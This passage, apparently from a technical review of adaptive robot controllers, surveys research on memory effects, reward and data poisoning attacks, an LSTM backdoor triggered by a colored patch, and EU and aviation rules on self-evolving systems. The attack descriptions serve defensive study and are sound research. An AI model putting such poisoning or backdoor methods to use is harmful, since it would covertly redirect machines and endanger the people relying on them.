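Experiments on games and mazes come closest to isolating the effect of memory. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, saved the hidden state of an agent that had already adapted to a maze, then restored it at the start of an episode. The agent typically settled on a good route in about 50 steps, compared with 250 when it started with an empty memory. Randomizing the parts of the hidden state most closely related to the route removed the advantage. The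 saved memory helped in this case, but the result confirms that memory alone can change what an agent does from the same starting point.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the agent's hidden state. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state soon returned to its normal pattern. In two games with moving opponents or prey, recovery took much longer.

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) altered recorded games by adding noise to one past image or shuffling the first few observations, then compared the network's later decisions with its original ones. A single noisy image could change decisions long afterward. The later observations were unchanged, so shuffling could affect later decisions only through memory. Shuffling also affected a transformer playing a cart-pole game, which shows that the problem isn't limited to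 recurrent networks. But the study measured only whether decisions changed on recordings, not whether those changes would have caused a failure.

Some experiments have directly manipulated robots' memory, though not to study attacks. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), researchers held simulated robots' hidden states at zero for the first 100 steps. The robots acted weakly during those steps and then recovered. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026), changing the speed of the memory's internal clock made a robot release a button or enter a passage too early or too late.

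Researchers could use Shi and colleagues' simulation to test whether disturbances defeat the controller through its memory. They could save the walking robot's physical state and the controller's hidden state, which serves as its memory, partway through an attack, while the robot can still recover. They could then stop the attack and resume from the same physical state, once with the saved memory and once with memory from an undisturbed run. If the robot fell only with the saved memory, the disturbances would have caused the fall by changing the controller's memory.

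## Can a false record of the past redirect a controller?

A disturbance changes what happens to the plant, so the controller records a real event. Someone who can edit the record can make the controller adapt to events that never happened, without touching the plant. The controller then moves the real robot based on the false record.

Under the simple controller, the scalar plant's next state is (a − â)·x. With a = 1.2 and x = 0.5, a false entry that lowers the estimate â to −0.8 makes the next state 1, while a correct estimate would make it 0. A person who knows the formula and can write the record can therefore choose any next state within the motor's reach. If the designer limits the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.4, that person can move the next state at most 0.1 from 0.

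Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, distinguishes *untargeted* attacks, which only degrade performance, from *targeted* attacks, which pursue a specific goal, such as making the control loop unstable. Redirecting a robot takes more than destabilizing it, because the attacker has to decide what the robot does instead of its task.

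### False rewards

Unlike most trained policies, an agent that uses in-context reinforcement learning still uses rewards after training ends, so false rewards can mislead it during deployment even though its weights never change. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) tested this on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which predicts the best action from a record of past steps.

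In this model, a false reward replaces the true one with probability ε at each step. The attacker has access to the true reward, while the agent receives only the recorded reward, with no indication of whether it was changed. The attacker is a program trained to minimize the agent's true reward, and it is penalized if its changes exceed a budget on average.

The simplest test is a *bandit*, in which the agent chooses among five actions 500 times. Each reward is the chosen action's average, which is between 0 and 1, plus noise. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, and choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

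Suppose the best action earns 0.8 on average and another earns 0.5. If the attacker subtracts 1 from the best action's reward in 40% of steps, its recorded average falls to 0.4. An agent that picks the action with the highest recorded average then switches to the other action and earns 0.3 less per step. An agent that accounts for possible tampering could do better, because the best action's recorded rewards form two clusters, and the larger one is still centered on 0.8.

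*Adversarial training* is meant to teach the transformer this kind of suspicion. Sasnauskas and colleagues gave each of 200 training tasks its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learned to do more harm, and the transformer learned to predict the best action from the falsified record. The table shows the average regret when ε = 0.4:

| Method | No attack | Attacker trained against this method | Random changes |
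|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| Transformer after adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Thompson sampling, robust version | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| UCB, robust version | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms, and the robust version of UCB discards the most extreme rewards. The researchers tuned the robust versions of both algorithms, but these still did far worse under attack than the adversarially trained transformer. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the transformer does better because it has learned which tasks are likely, so it can discount false rewards that would imply an implausible task.

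The defense did not help against random changes, which hurt the defended transformer more than any trained attacker did in this comparison. This may be because a trained attacker follows a pattern that reveals which action it is trying to hide. Results from another bandit, with ten actions whose rewards are related, fit this explanation. There the defended transformer had a regret of 1.4 when its own kind of attacker altered 20% of rewards, and 3.9 with no rewards altered.

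The first defense failed against an *adaptive* attacker, which reads the agent's past choices before it picks each false reward. This attacker raised the regret of the transformer from the basic adversarial training to 88. Training against adaptive attackers lowered that to 37 but raised regret without any attack from 14 to 21. Even when adaptive attackers could alter only one reward in ten, the undefended transformer's regret rose from 12 to 60.

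In a larger test, an agent searched a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals, one worth twice as much as the other. The attack cut the undefended transformer's reward from 307 to 144. The defended transformer earned 242 under attack and 267 without an attack, about 13% less than the undefended one's 307. In Miniworld, where the agent finds a box from small 3D images, the defended transformer earned 105 under attack and 113 without, a difference well within the uncertainty.

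All of this took place in software, and the attackers lowered the true reward without trying to make the agent follow a particular policy. The defense also requires the best action for every training task, which robot designers often don't have.

In *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues use adversaries earlier, in pretraining. They create several variants of each task, each with a fixed adversary that disturbs the environment, and train the transformer to predict the best action for each variant. This avoids having the agent and attackers keep adjusting to each other. To avoid having to find the best actions, a second version runs a pretrained model repeatedly on each variant and uses actions from its later, more successful attempts as training examples.

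In Dark Room, a grid world with a hidden goal, the first version earned the highest returns, particularly when disturbances were stronger or more unusual than in training. These adversaries change what happens, but the agent's record of events remains true, so a longer record can reveal the disturbance. But if the record is false, a longer one may only make the agent more confident in a mistake.

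### False measurements of the plant

Engineers sometimes compute a controller directly from a recorded experiment, without building a model of the plant. They apply a series of inputs, store the resulting states, and calculate a feedback rule that stabilizes every plant consistent with the data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that someone who can alter the stored states can make every such rule fail.

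The argument is short for the scalar plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t). Suppose the falsified data look as though they came from a plant with a + δ in place of a. The engineer chooses a rule u = K·x that stabilizes this apparent plant, so a + δ + K lies between −1 and 1. The real loop multiplies the state at each step by

a + K = (a + δ + K) − δ

The term in brackets has magnitude less than 1, so if |δ| is at least 2, the whole expression has magnitude greater than 1 and the real loop is unstable.

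For example, if a = 1.2 and δ = −2, the apparent plant has a coefficient of −0.8. The engineer might choose K = 0.8, which would bring the apparent plant to zero in one step but double the real deviation at every step. Leaving the plant alone would also look safe, since −0.8 is stable, but the real deviation would grow by 20% per step. With δ = −1, some rules that look stable also stabilize the real plant. For instance, K = −0.7 gives a coefficient of −0.5 for the apparent plant and 0.5 for the real one.

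The attacker doesn't need to know a or the engineer's method. Digge and colleagues show that the attacker can also choose false states that some linear plant could have produced, so the engineer can't detect the change by checking for such a plant. They confirmed this by simulating a chemical reactor with four state variables, using 15 steps of data. The calculated controller appeared stable on the falsified data, but the simulated reactor diverged.

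However, the guarantee requires the false record to differ greatly from the true one. In the reactor simulation, the false states moved far from the true ones after a few steps. An engineer who knew from physics that the value of a must be between 0.5 and 1.5 would reject data implying that it is −0.8. A short, supervised trial of the new controller would probably also expose the problem.

Much smaller changes can be enough if the attacker knows how the engineer calculates the controller. Russo and Proutiere (2021) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)* on a simulated flexible transmission, a standard benchmark for digital control. The attacker could change the recorded inputs and outputs by up to a set percentage of each signal's overall size. With random test inputs, changes of 10% to the inputs and 5.7% to the outputs made 75% of 512 simulated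 loops unstable. When the limit for the inputs was 20%, 89% became unstable. Random changes hardly affected the controller's performance.

Changing only the outputs destabilized at most 0.2% of loops. Russo and Proutiere conclude that engineers should check the integrity of the recorded inputs especially carefully. This is practical for robots, because a robot's computer issues the commands itself and can keep a second, protected copy.

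Their results on informative data are less clear. In theory, richer signals make it harder to shift the calculated controller. But random inputs, which are richer than a short pulse, led to more unstable loops. With the pulse, at most 47% of loops were unstable. The attack in these tests was designed to maximize the error in the controller's design, not to cause instability, so the tests don't show which kind of experiment is safer.

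Russo's later paper examines whether statistical tests can detect such changes. In one example, the plant is x(t+1) = 0.7·x + 0.5·u + w, and unrelated random numbers with the same distribution replace the recorded inputs. Tests on the inputs alone do not detect the replacement. But the estimated effect of the input falls from 0.5 toward zero as data accumulate, and a controller that divides by this estimate would apply very large inputs.

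A test that compares inputs with the plant's movement does much better. Russo calculated an *F-statistic*, which here is large when the inputs help explain the movement. With 1,000 samples, it was about 233 for the true record and 0.15 for the false one. Russo also designed an attack that evades common tests of this kind, so passing them doesn't prove that a record is genuine.

These results concern controllers that an engineer calculates once. Smith and colleagues' cart-pole transformer also starts from a stored recording, but that recording leaves its context after 1.25 seconds. A false recording could make the pole fall before then. To mislead the transformer for longer, an attacker would have to keep falsifying new entries. Digge and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the transformer, because it assumes a fixed linear rule that stabilizes the plant in the data. The transformer might do better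 than the proof suggests by falling back on a default behavior. It might also do worse, because nothing guarantees how it will respond to an unfamiliar record.

### Poisoning a controller that is still learning

An engineer who calculates a controller offline can inspect it before the plant moves, but a controller that learns online uses each new estimate immediately, and the resulting movement becomes part of its next data. *Regret Bounds for LQ Adaptive Control Under Database Attacks (Extended Version)* (Chekan and Langbort, 2020) studies online linear-quadratic control when an attacker changes the stored data from which the controller estimates the plant, but not the sensors or actuators.

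An algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári keeps a *confidence set*, a set of plants that very probably includes the real one. False data can shift the set so far that it no longer contains the real plant, and the usual proof of low regret then fails. One proposed defense is to enlarge the set enough to allow for the attack.

The safety filter that narrows its range for a from its own measurements shows what this costs. In the earlier example, a record that gave an action as 0.4 instead of 0.25 led the filter to exclude the real value, 1.4. Suppose the filter allows for errors of up to 0.15 in the recorded action as well as disturbances of up to 0.05. The same step, from x = 0.5 to 0.95, then gives

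a = (0.95 − 0.4 ± 0.2)/0.5

or a range from 0.7 to 1.5. The real value is inside again, but the range is wider than the 1.0 to 1.4 that the designer assumed at the start. The filter is safe from this false entry because it has learned nothing from the step.

The designer also has to know how much an attacker could change the recorded action, because an error larger than the allowance could again leave the real plant outside the range.

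Whether a larger set is safer depends on how the controller uses it. A filter that guards against every plant in the set becomes more cautious. The algorithm in Chekan and Langbort's analysis is *optimistic*, meaning it acts as though the real plant were the one in the set that is easiest to control. Enlarging the set keeps the real plant inside, as the proof requires, but can also add plants that are easier to control than the real one. The defense preserves a bound on total cost, which, like other regret bounds, allows a large deviation at a single moment.

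A policy that adapts in context usually has no explicit confidence set to enlarge. Its designer can train it on false records, as Sasnauskas and colleagues did, but can't calculate how much falsification it will tolerate.

### A trigger kept in the hidden state

An attacker who helps train a network can prepare it to respond to a later signal. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* with an LSTM that guides an agent across a grid with holes. The agent sees only the nine cells around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, while the attacker wants it to reach the top left.

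Yang and colleagues trained one network to follow two policies, one that goes to the user's destination and one that goes to the attacker's. The network uses the attacker's policy when it sees a colored patch, called the *trigger*. They ran the same agent twice on the same grid. It went to the user's destination when there was no trigger, but showing the patch for a single step, at step 12, was enough to send it to the attacker's.

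After step 12, nothing in the agent's view distinguished the second run from an ordinary one, so only the hidden state could keep the agent on its new course. However, the agent's memory that the patch had appeared was accurate, and the altered weights determined what the agent did with that information.

The attack therefore requires tampering with training. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who shares a finished model online or sells training as a service. The user tests the model, finds that it works, and deploys it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. The network could also wait before changing its behavior, which would make the cause harder to trace, and a second trigger could return it to normal.

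The attack isn't easy to carry out. One network has to learn both policies without forgetting either, and a harmless pattern may set off the hidden policy, which could alert the user. The demonstration used a small simulated grid, not a robot.

Clearing the hidden state should return such an agent to its normal policy, at least until the trigger appears again, but the altered weights remain. Yang and colleagues describe existing defenses for image classifiers, where backdoors use spare capacity in the network. Removing little-used parts of the network or training it further on clean data can disable a backdoor. Sophisticated attacks can survive either measure alone, so combining the two works better. For a recurrent policy, a test of such a defense would have to continue long after the trigger disappears, since the harmful behavior may come later.

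### Stored demonstrations and documents

Some agents keep a library of past experience and retrieve the entries that seem relevant. Sasnauskas and colleagues name agents built on language models as a prime example of systems at risk, because outside tools and retrieved documents can add false material to their context. The demonstrations these researchers cite involve software connected to language models, not robots.

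The same weakness could affect a physical machine, such as the robot arm that Sridhar and colleagues taught with about 20 demonstrations. The closer a stored image is to the current view, the more weight the arm gives to the action stored with it. If someone added a false demonstration with an image at a distance of 0.02 from the current view, its action would get a weight of 82%.

In the bandit tests, a false reward was one of hundreds in the record, and its influence shrank as true ones accumulated. In a library of demonstrations, having many genuine entries offers little protection, because the closest entry dominates however many others there are. This follows from Sridhar and colleagues' formula. They used genuine demonstrations, so the attack hasn't been tried on the arm. A designer could reduce the risk by capping the weight of any single entry and recording who added each demonstration,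 but the cap would also make the robot copy good demonstrations less closely.

### Choosing the behavior or only spoiling it

An attacker who can shift a controller's parameters toward chosen values may still not get the behavior those values were meant to produce. Russo and Proutiere prove that an attacker who can change the recorded inputs without limit can make the engineer's method return any parameters, provided the data are informative enough. They then tried a limited version of the attack, which targeted a controller with all its parameters three times their normal size.

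The calculated parameters moved quickly toward the target as the attacker was allowed larger changes. But changing the inputs by 10% and the outputs by 5.7% barely altered the plant's response to a command. That response resembled the attacker's target for slow and fast signals but not for those in between, where the target had a strong resonance. This attacker could make the loop unstable much more easily than make it behave as planned.

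| False or misused record | Where tested | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (Sasnauskas and colleagues) | Simulated choices, grids and 3D rooms | Lower reward |
| Stored plant data, large changes (Digge and colleagues) | Proof and simulation | Certain instability |
| Stored plant data, small changes (Russo and Proutiere) | Simulation | Frequent instability; a chosen response only in part |
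| Data of a controller that is still learning (Chekan and Langbort) | Mathematical analysis | Higher cost |
| Hidden state, after tampering with training (Yang and colleagues) | Simulated grid | A destination chosen in advance |

None of these experiments used a physical robot. The only attacker who chose the agent's destination had also trained its network. With an untampered network, an attacker would have to find a record that produces the desired action and then keep that record convincing as the real plant responds. A library of demonstrations may be easier to exploit because the robot is designed to copy them.

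A fixed safety filter doesn't depend on the record, so it could still block collisions. But it would not have stopped Yang and colleagues' agent, because the agent avoided the holes on its way to the wrong corner.

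## What do safety rules require of a controller whose behavior changes in use?

Regulators usually approve a type of machine before it goes on sale and expect every copy to behave like the one they examined. But two identical robots that adapt can behave differently after a week of different work. Aviation authorities and the European Union have begun to write rules for systems that keep learning. However, terms such as "learning" and "self-evolving" are hard to apply when a controller's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes.

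Three controllers from earlier sections show where the rules' wording is clear and where it isn't. The walking robot trained with RMA has fixed weights and a half-second history. The robot arm in RICL also has fixed weights, but users can keep adding to its library of demonstrations. The Unitree Go2 controller changes its weights by periodically retraining its policy on board.

### Aviation

The FAA, which regulates US aviation, has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance. It calls for different assurance methods for *learned* AI, which is static in operation, and *learning* AI, which keeps changing. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the FAA's view that engineers can assure learned AI "as part of the system design and validation". Learning AI is harder to assure because such systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", as quoted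 in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Tests before release can't rule out such changes, so developers would also need evidence from operation. The FAA suggests gaining experience first with experimental aircraft and small drones.

The Go2's method is clearly learning AI. RMA's policy is probably learned AI, because engineers can test its response to half-second histories before release. But Military Aerospace describes learning models as ones that continually incorporate adaptations into their reasoning. That could also describe a network that re-estimates its load ten times a second. The growing library is the least clear case, because engineers validate the system before its later entries exist.

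EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is further along in writing rules. Its machine learning guidance, dated March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*), covers *Level 1* systems, which assist people, and *Level 2* systems, which work together with them. The main evidence is what EASA calls learning assurance, in which the developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the training data cover them, and verifies the trained model. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for the same two levels, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

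The website 120magl reports that the 2025 proposal excludes online learning systems and any system whose failure could be catastrophic. "Online learning" usually means updating weights during operation, so the first exclusion covers the Go2's method but probably not the other two. The second exclusion may matter more for flight control, because it would cover a controller like the X-15's, whose failure can destroy the aircraft, even if the controller doesn't adapt.

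### Machinery

Ground robots usually come under machinery law in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. In a *Joint industry position*, manufacturers asked for at least 24 more months before the regulation's assessment procedures for AI safety functions take effect. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026, but an August 2026 note on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website still gives the January 2027 date. The regulation exempts machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

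The strictest assessment procedure covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as systems of this kind built into a machine. Their manufacturers must use a *notified body*, an independent organization authorized to assess products. Manufacturers of products on a second list can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements (Machinery Expert Group, 2026).

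A *safety function* is a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping a robot before it hits someone is a safety function, but making it walk usually is not. A manufacturer can therefore avoid the strictest procedure by using a fixed filter for all safety functions, however much the policy adapts. The procedure may apply if the filter itself learns from recent measurements, as Lin and colleagues' filter does.

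Even then, the notified body examines only the embedded safety system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). That examination could miss problems that arise when the filter and the policy interact, such as the violent thrashing of Mohnot and colleagues' humanoid. The manufacturer's risk assessment must still cover the complete machine.

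The Machinery Regulation sets some requirements for self-evolving control systems even if they perform no safety function. These systems must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must also assess the hazards it can foresee from the ways the machine's behavior is intended to evolve.

The law also forbids a machine from changing its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazard. The earlier filter that narrowed its range for the unknown number *a* could violate this requirement, because it let the plant cross its limit when the value of *a* later rose. A filter that can only widen its range would be much easier to defend.

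Manufacturers must protect safety-critical data against accidental or deliberate corruption. A library of demonstrations would probably count as safety-critical data if the robot's safety depended on it. Access controls could keep out many false entries, but they wouldn't stop the robot from accurately recording a misleading event.

### Does adapting in context count as self-evolution?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, a system evolves only if its learned parameters change after sale. The law's recitals (its explanatory paragraphs) give this reading some support. Recital 55 of the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain automated functions. Other passages refer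 to a learning phase and to evolution during the product's life. On this reading, a controller that adapts in context would not count as evolving, because its history is just another input, like a temperature reading, while its policy and the rule that updates its memory stay the same and can be assessed before sale.

The law can also be read more broadly, because it refers to self-evolving "behaviour" rather than self-changing weights, and behavior that is only "partially" self-evolving is enough. SCARED's agent learns where the obstacles are from collisions, so it would be odd to call its software incapable of learning. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment partly because these systems are opaque and depend on data, and a hidden state can be just as opaque as weights.

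Intertek (2025), a certification company, goes further and counts networks that never change after training as "evolving", so even an image classifier with no memory would qualify. The law doesn't define the word, so this reading is possible, but it would make the word almost redundant. Intertek sells compliance services for this law, so it has a commercial interest in a broad scope.

The Go2's on-board updates count as self-evolution on every reading. The growing library probably counts too, because a new demonstration can let the arm perform a new task. RMA is the hardest to classify because it uses machine learning and changes its behavior, but retains each measurement only briefly. If such a short memory were enough, many ordinary recurrent networks would also count.

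There is no official answer yet. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was unfinished. The guide won't be legally binding. Tobias Mahler sees the "self-evolving" wording as an attempt to make the law future-proof, according to *Embodied AI* (2025).

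### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its recitals describe adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. The word "may" means the Act also covers systems that never change, so adaptiveness mainly affects what the provider has to do after release.

A provider normally has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment. It is less clear how precisely the provider must determine them. In the scalar example, the designer fixes the formula for the estimate in advance, but the estimate itself depends on what the plant does. If the designer confines the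 estimate to between 1.0 and 1.4, an assessor can test the whole range, but a transformer's memory has no comparably simple range to test.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the European Commission has not said whether a change in behavior counts as "foreseen" if its limits are known but its course is unpredictable.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Controllers with fixed weights can also have such loops, because their actions shape the history they take as input next. It is as unclear under the Act as under machinery law whether adapting in context with fixed weights counts as continuing to learn.

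Most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes this as reorganizing the obligations rather than removing them, but notes that the effect will depend on the details.

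The Commission must carry over the requirements of Article 15 but need not carry over the exemption for planned changes in Article 43(4). However, machinery law has a similar rule. A change is a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures, so adaptation that the manufacturer designed would normally not count. A user who teaches an arm to handle knives might well make such a modification, and would then have to arrange a new conformity assessment.

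The table applies the four texts to the three controllers. The machinery column assumes that the controller performs a safety function.

| Controller | FAA roadmap | EASA proposal | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, short history | Probably learned AI | Probably not excluded as online learning | Disputed | Doubtful whether it "continues to learn" |
| Fixed weights, long stored memory | Unclear | Unclear | Probably self-evolving | Unclear, but a stronger case for learning |
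| Weights updated in operation | Learning AI | Excluded | Self-evolving; notified body required | Continues to learn; planned changes exempt from reassessment |

### Robot standards and the problem of stopping

Technical standards turn these general requirements into design rules. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) suggests ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, as a candidate for a mobile robot among people. That paper and *ARC-2* (2026) cite the 2014 edition, while *Embodied AI* cites a 2025 edition for service robots, so manufacturers should check which edition their assessor uses. In 2025, ISO was also working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

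Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades the reliability of safety functions by *performance level*. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate largely from the known failure rates of parts such as sensors and relays. This method works for a simple filter, but an adaptive network can respond wrongly to an unusual history even when every part is working.

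*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) argues that robot standards assume a robot's behavior is fixed before certification and give no clear way to recertify the robot as it changes. It also argues that changes outside the weights are easier to audit. This is true of a library of demonstrations, which a person can inspect, but much less true of a hidden state.

Legged robots are harder to stop safely because they can fall over if their motors lose power. The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to cut the power once the machine has stopped. It also allows an operational stop that leaves the power on, as long as the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. A standing robot could use an operational stop, but its balance controller would have to keep working to keep it from falling on someone. That could make balancing a safety function, and an adaptive balance controller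 might then need assessment by a notified body after all. A simpler solution is to have a fixed controller lower the robot to the ground before the power goes off.

### A safety case for one robot

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can address the specific ways one controller adapts, unlike a fixed set of tests. *ARC-2* cites work on *dynamic* safety cases, which developers keep up to date throughout a product's life. But the developer usually writes the argument and can leave out an inconvenient hazard, so an independent assessor has to look for what is missing.

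A developer might want to show that a wheeled warehouse robot will stop before hitting a person in its path. The robot's recurrent network has fixed weights but adapts to the robot's load and the floor.

The argument starts with a bounded operating range. Suppose the robot carries at most 50 kg, drives at up to 1 meter per second, and uses only dry floors with a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.5. If it takes t = 0.2 seconds to react, its stopping distance is

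v·t + v²/(2·μ·g) = 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 meters

where v is the speed and g is gravity. On a wet floor with μ = 0.2, the distance would be 0.46 meters. The developer therefore needs measurements of the floor and a reliable way to keep the robot out of wet areas.

Next, the developer has to limit the values that the robot's memory (its hidden state) can take. One way is to record the range of each number in the hidden state during testing, and switch to a fixed controller if any number leaves its range. This doesn't guarantee safety, because numbers that are each within range can still form a combination that never came up in testing. The tests should therefore also start from hidden states saved late in long, varied runs, including runs with disturbances.

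Requiring regular memory resets keeps operation closer to the test conditions. Suppose the robot stops and clears its memory at least every 30 minutes. If it completes 3,000 independent half-hour test runs without failing, the developer can state with 95% confidence that it fails in at most about 0.1% of such runs. The reset also erases what the robot has learned about its load, so it should move slowly at first when it restarts.

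Even this evidence isn't enough by itself. At a failure rate of 0.1% per run, a hundred robots that each make 16 runs a day would average 1.6 failures a day.

The robot therefore needs an independent filter. It could be a fixed program on a separate computer, with its own laser scanner and direct control of the brakes. The filter must not use the policy's memory or the policy's estimate of the floor. The developer should test it with deliberately dangerous commands, such as full speed toward an obstacle, because a competent policy would rarely trigger it. The developer should also test the filter and policy together, in case the filter's corrections disrupt the policy's behavior.

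After release, the operator has to check that the assumptions still hold. Suppose the filter intervened once in every 100 test runs. In 1,000 runs at a customer's site, the operator would expect about 10 interventions. If the rate hadn't changed and the interventions were independent, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 1,000 runs would have 25 or more. A count that high would justify slowing the robots down until engineers find the cause.

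The Machinery Regulation requires a machine with self-evolving behavior to keep data on its safety software's decisions for one year. The robot should also save the policy's hidden state at each intervention, because engineers can't reproduce the policy's action without that state.

The other two kinds of controller would need different arguments. Clearing the arm's library would erase the tasks users had taught it, so someone would have to approve each new demonstration and record where it came from. Resetting the Go2's memory would not undo changes to its weights, so the developer would have to show that the update rule can produce only safe policies, or test each new policy before the robot uses it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* likewise treats updates, rather than individual actions, as what needs approval.
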